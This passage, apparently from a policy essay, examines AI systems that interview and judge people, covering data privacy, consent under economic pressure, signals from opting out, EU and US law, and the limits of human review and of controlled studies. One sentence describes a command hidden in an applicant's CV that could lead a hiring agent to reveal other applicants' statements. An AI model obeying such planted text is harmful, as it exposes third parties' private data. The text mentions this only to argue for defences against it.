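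Shorter interviews also reveal a lot. In an exploratory test on 100 of the original agents, Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview. The agents' accuracy fell only from 85% to 79% of the participants' own consistency. The remaining fifth of a two-hour interview is 24 minutes, about as long as many job interviews with an AI agent. But a job interview would probably reveal less about a person's politics or family, because a random fifth of a life story still touches on both.

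### People who agreed to be simulated

The agent bank has the most detailed protections, and they cover the participants, whom the data describe, rather than the users, who are researchers questioning the agents. An employer is to an applicant much as a researcher is to a participant, so the agent bank is a better model for evaluation than a personal assistant is.

The interviews contain very private material. One participant, asked for the story of their life, described a childhood head injury, deep depression at school and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Replacing names with pseudonyms does not make such a transcript anonymous. Park and colleagues therefore worked on the consent process with their university's ethics board for more than six months, and they warned participants that personal details might leak despite the precautions. Participants knew that the interviewer was an AI, and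 it was instructed not to force an answer from anyone who explicitly refused a question for privacy reasons.

In deciding how to give access to the agents, the team considered which tasks people may submit, how the agents' answers are presented, and who may use the system. Researchers can freely obtain combined answers to fixed tasks, such as a standard survey. They must pass a review before asking individual agents open questions, because someone who can ask anything might work out who a participant is. The team keeps the raw interviews, audits how researchers use the agents and forbids commercial use. Participants can withdraw, and the team promised that for 25 years it would honour requests to remove data.

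The team's 2025 brief proposes a log of everything each agent is used for, which the person behind the agent could read. People could also withdraw permission after granting it. The brief suggests that funders make such protections a condition of research grants, and that policymakers consider rights of access and deletion. The proposed log goes well beyond the one suggested in 2023, which was meant to help platforms catch misuse. The earlier log would itself store everything a person had said to the agent.

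### What an AI judge remembers

You et al. discuss evaluation directly, though mostly of other AI systems' output. They warn that an AI judge with a lasting memory can leak sensitive data or make an "unauthorized inference about user attributes". They consider the risk greater in medicine, law and education, where evaluations often rely on confidential information.

In the systems that You and colleagues describe, personalised memory mostly stores the preferences of the user, the person whose standards the judge applies. When an agent marks essays, the user is the teacher, but the confidential work belongs to the students. A rule that protected only the user's data would leave the students' work unprotected.

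You and colleagues also want future judges to manage their memories more actively, deciding for themselves when to record a new preference, update a standard or discard old feedback. Discarding outdated material could help applicants, but an agent learns a recruiter's preferences partly from how the recruiter reacts to them. If the hotel's recruiter rejected the woman who found night shifts exhausting, the agent might record that this recruiter dislikes applicants who complain about their hours. Deleting the woman's file would not delete that record, because it is stored as a fact about the recruiter. The record might no longer identify her, but it would still affect later applicants who mentioned being tired.

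### Whether the protections reach the person judged

There is a good case that these frameworks can also protect people who don't use the agents. Collecting less data, restricting access to it and deleting it on time work the same way whoever the information is about. An agent that resists hijacking also protects everyone in its memory, since a command hidden in one applicant's CV might otherwise cause it to reveal what other applicants had said. Trask and colleagues provide a principle that covers non-users, and the agent bank shows what rules based on the data subject can look like. The hotel could adapt most of those rules.

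| Rule for people simulated | Version for the hotel's applicants | What applicants would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A review before researchers can question individual agents | Only the recruiter for this vacancy can open the transcript | A way to check who has opened it |
| Open access only for fixed tasks | Managers can search transcripts only for the job's stated requirements | Protection from inferences that affect the score |
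| Withdrawal and removal of data | The hotel deletes an interview on request | A way to withdraw without losing the job |
| A proposed log that participants can read | Applicants can see each use of their interview | Knowledge that the agent and its log exist |

The measure in the second row would prevent a good deal of harm. A manager who can ask an archive of interviews anything could ask which applicants seem likely to have children soon. Limiting searches to weekend availability and experience would rule out that question.

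The last column shows why copying the rules would not be enough. Unlike the user of a personal assistant, the hotel applicant did not choose the agent and cannot change its settings or clear its memory, so each protection depends on the hotel's willingness to provide it. The hotel has some reason to do so, since a leak would be embarrassing and expensive, but it may also want to keep the data because it might help fill the next vacancy.

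Deletion can hurt an applicant the hotel has rejected, because she may need the interview transcript to challenge the decision. The hotel should offer her a copy before deleting it. A participant in the agent bank doesn't face this problem, since she loses nothing she needs when she asks the team to remove her interview.

She also cannot see what the agent has stored. Trask and colleagues think it important that users can find out what an assistant "knows" and assumes about them. The same principle would require the hotel to show applicants the agent's conclusions. An employer could reasonably worry that publishing the scoring rules in advance would help applicants game the interview, but this worry applies much less to telling an applicant afterwards that the agent inferred she was unwell.

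Trask and colleagues describe two technical protections that also have limits in evaluation. One is *input privacy*, which means processing information without giving anyone else a copy of it, for example by computing on encrypted data. The hotel could then receive a rating without holding the transcript, but its recruiter could not check the rating against the applicant's words, so the human review of the interview would be a formality.

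The other is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training so that a model behaves almost identically whether or not any one person's data went into it. In the standard definition, for every possible result,

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data),

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. This suits a company that trains a model on old interviews, because no single applicant's words would have much effect on what the model later produces.

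Differential privacy cannot protect an interviewee from the evaluation itself, which is supposed to depend on what she says. If ε is 0.1, changing her answers can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. An agent that rejects her 10% of the time after a brilliant interview could reject her at most about 11% of the time if she had said nothing, so it would keep her answers private by almost ignoring them.

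Some applicants may not know that an agent is involved. The builders of the simulated town proposed that generative agents should always disclose that they are computer programs, to prevent people from forming unsuitable attachments to them. The rule would also help applicants, and the Philippine interviewing agent already follows it. But it works only when the agent talks to the applicant. If an agent reads the transcript of a human interview or searches an archive of past applicants, the employer would have to tell applicants about it.

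The university's ethics board, which had no stake in the results, could also question the researchers' plans for the agent bank before anyone gave an interview. None of these frameworks gives applicants a similar outside check, so an employer that followed the best of them would still judge its own compliance unless the law required more.

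## Consent, refusal and appeal when a livelihood is at stake

How far an employer can answer these worries by pointing to an applicant's agreement depends on what she would have lost by refusing. The hotel told the applicant that an AI agent would interview her, and she went ahead when she could have applied elsewhere.

### Three people who agree

The usual model for consent is the informed consent that researchers must obtain from the people they study. *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026) suggests that this model offers some insight into what meaningful consent to AI would look like. On this model, consent is valid if it is *informed* (the person understands what will happen and what could follow), *voluntary* (nobody forces or unduly pressures her to agree) and *revocable* (she can withdraw her consent later).

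Suppose the same agent interviews a paid study participant, an employed woman looking for a better job, and an unemployed woman whose benefit depends on applying for work. Many countries set this condition and reduce or suspend payments to people who turn down suitable jobs. Local rules, and perhaps the caseworker, determine whether refusing an AI interview counts as turning down a job, so the claimant may not know whether refusing would put her benefit at risk.

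| | Informed | Voluntary | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study participant | An ethics board checks what the researchers tell her | Refusing costs her the fee | She can leave, and often have her data removed |
| Employed applicant | Depends on the employer | Refusing costs her a chance of a better job | She can end the call, but the employer keeps what it has learned |
| Benefit claimant | Depends on the employer | Refusing may cost her the job and her income | Ending the call may count as refusing |

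An employer can fix the problem in the first column by explaining things properly. The problem in the last column is harder to fix, because withdrawing after a rejection may get an applicant's transcript deleted but will not reverse the decision. The main difference between the two job seekers is what each would lose by refusing.

One can reasonably argue that the claimant's consent is voluntary. A patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative either, yet the surgeon may still operate with the patient's consent. If need made consent invalid, poor people could hardly agree to anything important, and employers would have to stop interviewing the people who most need work. The employer has also made the claimant an offer rather than a threat, under a distinction that the philosopher Robert Nozick made influential. A threat leaves a person worse off if she refuses than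 she would otherwise have been, while an offer, such as an interview, only adds an option. The claimant would also be under the same pressure to attend an interview with a human.

That argument considers only the employer. The benefit office does threaten the claimant, since it will take away money she would otherwise receive. The office could reply that the money always came with conditions, but agreeing to look for work does not necessarily mean agreeing to be questioned by software. The comparison with surgery is also weaker than it looks, because nobody can excuse the patient from her illness, whereas the employer could offer the claimant a human interviewer, or the office could promise not to penalise her for asking for one. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti has argued that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. On that view, the patient's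 choice would not be voluntary either, and the surgeon's justification would have to rest partly on the good the operation does her.

Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying what the consent is supposed to justify. The claimant's consent is enough to let the interview go ahead, because ignoring it would only make her worse off. But it is much too weak to show that she has no objection, or to waive protections that she doesn't need to give up for the interview, such as a limit on reusing her transcript. An employer that wants to train a model on her answers should ask her separately and make sure that refusing cannot affect the result of her interview.

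*Acquiescence* is going through with an evaluation one objects to because the consequences of refusing are too severe. From the outside, it looks the same as willing consent. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a deeper version of the problem, in which people appear to make a meaningful choice about something that will change their lives while their ability to become capable of choosing is weakened. A job application usually matters less than the irrevocable choices Ji describes, but a claimant who clicks "continue" on her fortieth application has a somewhat similar problem.

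### Why an opt-out can carry a cost

The job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed highly valued the option of a human evaluation from the start. That option may not fully solve this problem, because using it can put applicants at a disadvantage, most obviously through delay. An agent can call tonight, while a recruiter may have no free slot until the employer has filled the job.

A less obvious drawback of offering a choice is that employers can infer something about applicants from what they choose. Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi study this in *Choice as Signal*, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises. They used the Philippine experiment that produced the 78% figure, which randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. They modelled applicants' behaviour using the applicants' choices,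 recruiters' decisions and how long new employees stayed, and compared three scenarios.

| Scenario | Employer | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer ignores the choice | Loses | Applicants gain overall | Applicants gain overall |
| The employer uses the choice, and applicants don't know | Gains a lot | Gain | Lose |
| The employer uses the choice, and applicants know | Gains slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

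In the first scenario, applicants pick the interviewer with whom they expect to look better. An employer that doesn't adjust for this when reading the results hires more people, including more poor matches. In the second, the employer adjusts for it and chooses more accurately, which hurts weaker applicants. In the third, both sides act strategically. Presumably the gains shrink because some applicants now choose whichever interviewer makes them look good, so the choice becomes less informative. Weaker applicants still do worse than they would if the employer assigned interviewers at random.

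In a made-up example of how the signal works, 300 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and 70% of the strong applicants and about 81% of the others choose the AI.

| | Chose the AI | Chose a human | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Other applicants | 570 | 130 | 700 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Share who are strong | 27% | 41% | 30% |

Most people in both groups prefer the AI, yet someone who chose a human is about one and a half times as likely to be strong. An employer that knows this can change its decision about two people who perform equally well. Say that strong applicants are three times as likely as others to give a good interview, whoever conducts it. If the employer ignores the choice, the odds that a person with a good interview is strong are

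3 × 300 : 700 = 900 : 700, or about 56%.

The odds of being strong are 630 to 570 for a person who chose the AI, a chance of about 53%, and 270 to 130 for a person who chose a human, a chance of about 68%. If the employer hires only people with at least a 55% chance of being strong, it will hire the person who chose a human and reject the one who chose the AI, even if they gave the same interview.

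Here the applicants who accept the AI are at a disadvantage. If stronger applicants preferred the AI, the disadvantage would shift to those who asked for a human, though their reasons might have nothing to do with ability. A disabled applicant might ask for a human because she wants to control when she mentions her disability, but an employer going by its statistics would see her as someone with a weakness to hide.

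The losses in the second and third scenarios are predictions from the model, which was estimated on customer service jobs at one firm, and aren't evidence that employers already use applicants' choices this way. But they show that offering a choice isn't enough to protect applicants. The employer also has to hide the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision, which is difficult when the recruiter listens to a recording of an AI voice. Chicago Booth suggests that policy may need to limit how employers use personal data or require arbitrary assignment of interviewers. Arbitrary assignment would take away the choice, so employers could no longer infer anything from it. That would help the weaker applicant but not the one who objects to AI interviews on principle.

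An appeal avoids most of this problem because it comes after the decision. The employer could still hold it against someone who applies again.

### What the law provides

Some legal rules give people rights they can invoke themselves, such as a right to have a human review a decision. Others impose duties that an employer must fulfil whether or not anyone asks, usually with a regulator overseeing them. An applicant can't invoke a right if she never learns that software scored her. The employer's duties can still protect her, but if the employer ignores them, she often can't do much about it.

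| Rule | What the person can invoke | What the employer or supplier must do unasked | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, a challenge to the decision | Avoid solely automated decisions unless an exception applies | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No individual remedy | Make sure people know they are talking to an AI | In force since August 2026 |
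| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No individual remedy | Assign competent overseers and inform the people evaluated | Starts December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing until she asks | Reach uncertain |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Information about the data used; a request for another process, which the employer may refuse | Annual bias audit and advance notice | In force |
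| California privacy rules | An opt-out or appeal, with exceptions, and information about the decision | Notice before use | Deadline for existing uses is January 1, 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | A description of her own data | Human corroboration and written notice | Starts July 1, 2027, for employees only |

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* credit case, the Court of Justice held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, so a person is protected without having to object. An employer may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention,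 express her point of view and contest the decision.

The consent exception applies only if consent is freely given. According to the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, consent is not freely given if someone cannot refuse without detriment, and it is a doubtful basis where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially with a public authority. Under this test, the employed applicant might be able to give valid consent, but the benefit claimant probably could not, regardless of how the philosophical question about her consent is resolved.

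The biggest gap in Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a manager really weighs each case, the article doesn't apply, even if the manager usually follows the AI's recommendation. The *SCHUFA* ruling narrows the gap by treating a score as a decision when others rely on it heavily, but an applicant would have to find out how heavily the employer relied on her score.

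The AI Act does not leave the same gap. Draft guidelines from the European Commission state that human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. In one of the Commission's examples, which closely matches the claimant's situation, a public employment agency's system ranks jobseekers for vacancies, and caseworkers may rely heavily on it to cope with the volume of applications. The system counts as high-risk because it affects whom the agency refers to employers.

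The European Commission's *Article 26*, an annotated text of that part of the Act, sets out the duties that follow from this status. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

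Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. A supplier that lawfully sold one copy of a hiring system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The claimant whose agency already ranks her by software could therefore have to wait until then for the Act's full protection.

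Two provisions were not postponed. Since August 2, 2026, the Act's transparency rules have covered AI that interacts directly with people, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, so applicants should be able to tell when an AI agent is interviewing them. The other provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that an employer based on a high-risk system's output. It applies even when a human made the decision, so it covers more cases than Article 22. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify them. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today could expect the employer to argue that it doesn't apply yet.

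New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before it is used, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under the city's rules the employer does not have to provide one.

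The rules also define the tools narrowly, covering a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can avoid the law by deciding, or claiming, that the score is one of several equally weighted factors. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that they had found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

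Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made clear that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems. The regulations give applicants grounds for a discrimination claim but no general right to have a human involved in the decision.

Under separate rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, larger businesses that already let software make significant decisions about people with no real human involvement must, from January 1, 2027, tell those people beforehand and let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it can also deny the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess how well people would do the job, provided that the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This exception covers much of what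 hiring software is used for, so many applicants may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

SB 947 governs decisions about people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), a sponsor of both bills. He signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, it may use the result only if a human corroborates it, and it must notify the employee in writing and give her a contact for questions.

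The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed or narrowed several protections for workers. One draft would have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Workers would have had a right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but now have a right only to a description of it. Employers must give notice only when they primarily relied on software to make a decision, whereas an earlier draft required notice even when software just assisted. The law still gives employees one useful advantage, because once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it either followed the rules or did not primarily rely on the system.

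The human check is also easier to satisfy than the word "corroborate" suggests, because the reviewer may rely on the same data that produced the result instead of using performance reviews or witness interviews. If a system recommends dismissing a driver because of faulty location records, a manager who rereads those records will find support for the recommendation.

### How well human review works

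Nearly all these rules rely on a human reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes. The research gives two opposing reasons to doubt that reviewers will do this.

Human reviewers may defer too much to AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations that favoured particular racial groups. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. No real job was at stake, so an experienced recruiter filling one might defer less. But the manager in the ICO's case study only glanced at the candidates marked red.

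Reviewers may also overrule good advice. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The more often managers overruled the test's recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Neither study involved a language model, and both measured success by outcomes such as staying in a job or appearing in court, which leave out other things a decision-maker may reasonably care about.

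*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that participants in a fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. The same participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. If recruiters behave this way, they will miss the AI's most confident mistakes and disagree with it in cases where it was right.

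Whether review improves accuracy overall depends on a simple comparison. Let *w* be the share of rejections that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong rejections that the reviewer reverses, and *f* the share of correct rejections that the reviewer reverses by mistake. Review leads to more correct decisions only if

c × w > f × (1 − w).

Suppose 20 of every 100 rejections are wrong, and a reviewer reverses half of those and 15% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 10 mistakes and makes 12 new ones. To break even, a reviewer would have to be four times as likely to reverse a wrong rejection as a correct one. Improving on the AI's accuracy gets harder as the AI gets better. If only 5 in 100 rejections were wrong, the reviewer would have to be 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong one as a correct one.

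This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a wrongful rejection may leave an applicant without pay for months, while interviewing one unsuitable person takes an hour of the employer's time. An employer that gives more weight to wrongful rejections would accept interviewing some extra unsuitable people.

Appeals work better than blanket review if wrongly rejected people are more likely to appeal than others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rejections are wrong, and 40% of the wrongly rejected people appeal but only 10% of the others do. The reviewer then sees 115 cases, 20 of them wrong, and must be just under five times as likely to reverse a wrong rejection as a correct one to fix as many mistakes as the review introduces. People need enough information to recognise a mistake, so notice and explanation make appeals more accurate as well as more respectful. The advantage over blanket review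 shrinks if, as Huq fears, the people who appeal are mainly the confident and well educated.

Review can also please applicants without correcting any mistakes. Zhao and Wei cite two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. If applicants respond to the promise of a review and cannot see how carefully the manager does it, an employer can get most of the goodwill by having a manager sign off on rejections without checking them.

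Article 14 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much. Awareness is a modest goal, because a reviewer who knows about over-reliance may still have too little time to check each file carefully.

### Five minutes per appeal

The time pressure on referees makes Nevada's plan to use AI in unemployment appeals troubling. Someone denied benefits can appeal to a human referee, who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. Under the plan, a Google system compares the hearing transcript and evidence with the law and earlier cases, then drafts a recommendation for the referee. Gizmodo reported in September 2024 that state officials hoped to cut the time needed to produce a ruling from about three hours to as little as five minutes. The officials also promised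 that a human would review every ruling before it was issued.

A 45-minute hearing produces roughly 6,750 words of transcript at an ordinary speaking pace. A person reading 240 words a minute would get through 1,200 of them in five minutes, less than a fifth. The referee heard the testimony and may remember it well, so five minutes could be enough for a simple case about a missed deadline. But it is too little time to check whether the draft misreports why someone left her job, which is often what the appeal is about. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the state would save that much time only if the review was cursory.

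Mistakes of this kind are also hard to correct later. The claimant can appeal to a board of review and then to court, but under Nevada law the court must accept the board's findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud. If an invented or distorted detail gets past the referee and the board, a judge may have little power to remove it.

The state has a serious argument for speed, because people waiting for a ruling may have no income, and a correct decision does much less good if they have already been evicted. But referees could spend 30 minutes on each ruling instead of three hours or five minutes. That would still save five-sixths of the original three hours, and it would give referees time to write down their own view of the disputed facts before opening the draft. The state could also put known errors into a small number of test drafts and count how many the referees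 caught.

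## Why controlled studies may understate people's objections

How much trouble employers and lawmakers should take over such protections depends partly on how strongly people object to being evaluated by AI. Most of the evidence comes from *controlled studies*: surveys, imagined scenarios and simulated tasks in which no real job, benefit or treatment depends on the evaluation. A simple argument suggests that these studies make the objections look weaker than they are:

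- controlled studies remove certain features of real evaluation, such as the risk of losing a job;
- those features are part of what makes people object;
- controlled studies therefore understate the objections.

The argument concerns *external validity*, the degree to which a study's results hold outside the study. It mainly challenges the overall level of participants' ratings, and other results from the same study can still hold. Suppose researchers give a random half of their participants an explanation, and those participants give higher fairness ratings than the rest. Explanations may well help real applicants too, even if all the ratings are much higher than real applicants would give.

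It also needs the missing features to make people object to AI in particular. Losing a job is unpleasant whoever makes the decision.

### A job interview without a job

Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) built an unusually realistic simulation for *Skin-Deep Bias* to test whether the apparent race and sex of an AI interviewer affect how people judge it. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the responses of 215 people from the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States.

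Participants imagined applying for a customer support job at a technology company. A lifelike talking avatar, run by the now outdated model GPT-4o mini, greeted them by name and asked four questions, such as how they would handle a frustrated customer. It could ask for clarification and follow up on short answers. The interview lasted about three minutes, and participants then rated the interviewer. Next, they clicked a button to see the hiring decision and watched the avatar reject them. Participants learned only after a last set of questions that everyone had received the same scripted rejection.

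| | Participant in the study | Applicant for a real job |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | None, since the £4.27 fee did not depend on the result | The job and its income |
| Leaving early | Allowed at any time | Usually ends the application |
| Rejection | From an imaginary job | From a job the applicant wanted |
| Records | A text transcript, which participants could ask the researchers to exclude | Possibly a recording, a transcript and a score, which the employer may reuse |
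| Exposure | One short interview | Perhaps dozens, with different employers |
| Outside check | A university ethics board approved the study beforehand | Often none before the interview |

Across the four avatars, about 73% of participants said they would do another AI interview, and 61% found AI acceptable for hiring. But they answered these questions after a short, polite conversation, before learning that they had been rejected. After the rejection, about 48% said the decision made them feel bad, and on average they rated its fairness slightly below the middle of the scale. Lau and colleagues did not ask again whether AI was acceptable for hiring, so the 61% doesn't reflect any effect of the rejection.

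The comparison between avatars is less vulnerable to this problem. Participants whose avatar was of a different race agreed slightly more than the other participants that their ethnicity had affected their treatment (an average of 2.19 out of 5, compared with 1.82). Real applicants might give higher ratings in both groups and still show a similar gap. The researchers accept that the lack of real consequences may have changed or weakened people's reactions.

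### Which way each missing feature pushes

Studies probably understate objections to errors when participants have nothing real to lose. Twenty participants in the simulated interview reported being interrupted because the software failed to recognise their speech. This was a nuisance for them, but a real applicant might lose a job over the same problem and would have much more reason to be angry.

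Surveys probably also understate objections because their respondents aren't actually rejected. Most never learn how the imagined system would have judged them, whereas most applicants for a popular job are turned down. Successful applicants may think better of the process than survey respondents do, but rejected applicants outnumber them.

An applicant who needs the job may resent an AI interview more because she has no choice, so a study that anyone can leave should understate her resentment. The same study could overstate how many people would refuse such an interview in practice, because applicants who need the job are less likely to walk away.

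Unequal power works in a similar way. A Prolific participant can call the avatar unfair in a feedback box and still collect the fee, while an applicant may worry that the employer will hold a complaint against her. Studies without this inequality leave out one cause of objections, but they also make objecting safer.

People should object more on privacy grounds when they know that lasting records will be kept. A study participant told that the researchers will keep only a transcript has little reason to fear that a future employer will find it. Real applicants may have good reason to worry but not know it, like some of the disabled job seekers in Kameswaran and colleagues' study before the researchers explained the technology. A study that fully describes its data practices may therefore record more worry than uninformed applicants feel, but less than they would feel if they knew what happened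 to their own data.

Ethics boards make part of this bias hard to avoid, because they require researchers to protect participants' data and are unlikely to let a team secretly pass interview recordings to participants' future employers. Controlled studies are therefore least able to reproduce the practices that people might object to most. The debriefing in *Skin-Deep Bias*, however, could not have softened participants' ratings, because it came after they had given them.

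Repeated automated rejections may make people angrier, especially if the same software is responsible for all of them, but repeated AI interviews may also come to feel routine. The American job seekers who chose between hiring systems preferred human involvement about as strongly whether or not AI had evaluated them before.

### The people who never enrol

People who refuse to deal with AI interviewers are unlikely to sign up for a study of them. *Skin-Deep Bias* also required a webcam, a microphone and consent to eye tracking, which would put off people who dislike being watched. Controlled studies may therefore miss some of the people whose objections matter most.

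Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people strongly object to AI interviews. If 20% of them joined a study of AI interviews, compared with 60% of everyone else, the study would recruit 40 strong objectors and 480 others. Strong objectors would make up about 8% of the sample but 20% of the population. Recruiting more people in the same way would not correct this imbalance.

People who do paid online studies are also used to being rated. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for small paid tasks, clients approve or reject each piece of work, and researchers often admit only workers with a good approval record. This experience may have led workers to accept automated judgement or to distrust it, but it seems more likely that those who hated it most have left.

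Many other studies rely on students. *Highly automated interviews*, by Langer, König and colleagues (2019), found only small differences between how students and employees reacted to such interviews. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried that students' age and work experience skew the results, but the study leaves out people in both groups who would not take part.

Small samples create a separate problem. Suppose that 5% of people would refuse an AI interview, roughly the share of applicants who ended one in the Philippine field experiment. The probability that a random group of 30 people contains none of them is

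0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, or about 21%.

If 5% of people would refuse, a study would need 59 participants to have at least a 95% chance of including one of them. Finding no refusals among 30 people is weak evidence that refusals are rare, because the true rate could still be as high as about 9.5%.

However, small samples do not understate refusal on average. About 45% of such groups would contain two or more refusers, suggesting a rate of at least 6.7%. The understatement comes from how researchers report results. They may not mention refusal if they see none, and may treat a single refusal as a technical dropout.

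Averages can hide strong objections even when the people who object take part. Suppose 95% of participants give AI interviews an average rating of 4 out of 5, and the other 5% give the lowest rating, 1. The overall average is then 3.85, a drop of 0.15. In a group of about 54, the typical size in *Skin-Deep Bias*, chance alone could easily move the average by twice that much. A researcher who looked only at averages would probably not notice that a few people found the process intolerable.

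### What happens when the stakes rise

The most direct way to test whether the missing features strengthen objections is to vary what is at stake. In *Highly-automated job interviews*, Langer, König and Papathanasiou (2019) asked 123 people in Germany, about three-quarters of them students, to imagine that a friend had an interview. Each participant watched a video in which either a human interviewer or a computer-generated character spoke to the friend. The researchers told half of each group that the interview would help decide whether the friend got a job, and the other half that it was only training.

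Participants thought the friend had less control over the automated interview, and they were less sure what to make of it. The automated interview also seemed particularly unfair when a job was at stake, as the argument predicts, but this result was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing ten outcomes. The correction required a p-value below 0.005 for the strongest result, and the p-value for fairness was 0.0067. If the stakes affected none of the ten outcomes, and the outcomes were independent, at least one result this strong would still appear about 6.5% of the time.

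The two situations differed in purpose as well as stakes. A training tool gives the friend feedback to help her, while a selection tool decides whether she goes any further. Participants may have disliked the idea of a machine passing judgement, regardless of the stakes.

Loans offer a cleaner comparison, because the lender does the same thing whatever the money is for. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) compared applications for a home loan and a holiday loan, and found that the higher stakes had no effect on perceived fairness. This counts only slightly against the argument, because participants imagined the loans and had nothing to lose in either case. If real loss changes people's reactions, a study that varies only imaginary loss could easily miss the effect.

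Wider evidence on imagined stakes is mixed. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 14 of which compared the perceived fairness of human and algorithmic decisions. Several found that people considered human decisions fairer, including in hiring, but others found the reverse or no difference. In one experiment, people thought algorithms were fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice. In another, people preferred humans for complex decisions and algorithms for simple ones. High-stakes decisions in real life are often complex, so some apparent effects of stakes may be doubts about whether software can handle a difficult case.

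### Watching an evaluation and going through one

People can react differently when they are the ones being evaluated, even when the stakes are imaginary. In *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, Langer and Landers (2021) review research on both people subject to decisions and observers. They warn that the field's heavy reliance on *vignettes* (short written scenarios) may limit how far its findings apply elsewhere.

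A small follow-up to the study of the friend's interview suggests what observers miss. Langer, König and Papathanasiou brought 69 women into a laboratory, where each answered five questions from either a human interviewer on a video call or a computer-generated interviewer. All of them then received negative feedback on their performance, so disappointment alone cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

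| Automated interview compared with a human on video | People watching a friend's interview | Women interviewed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the situation | Lower | Lower |
| Fairness | No clear difference | Lower |
| Personal warmth | No clear difference | Lower |
| Polite and respectful treatment | No clear difference | Worse |
| Privacy concerns | Slightly higher, though not after correction | No clear difference |

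This is some of the best support for the argument. The women noticed a lack of warmth and respect that the observers had not clearly seen, and warmth and respect matter most to the objections people would still have if the AI were accurate. The privacy result does not fit the argument, but nobody was going to use the women's answers to decide whether to hire them.

The comparison is still rough because the two studies differed in their participants, questions and negative feedback as well as in who was being interviewed, so no single difference explains the results. The automated interviewer was also a scripted character from before the era of language models, and a modern agent might seem warmer.

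### What a rejection does to people's judgement

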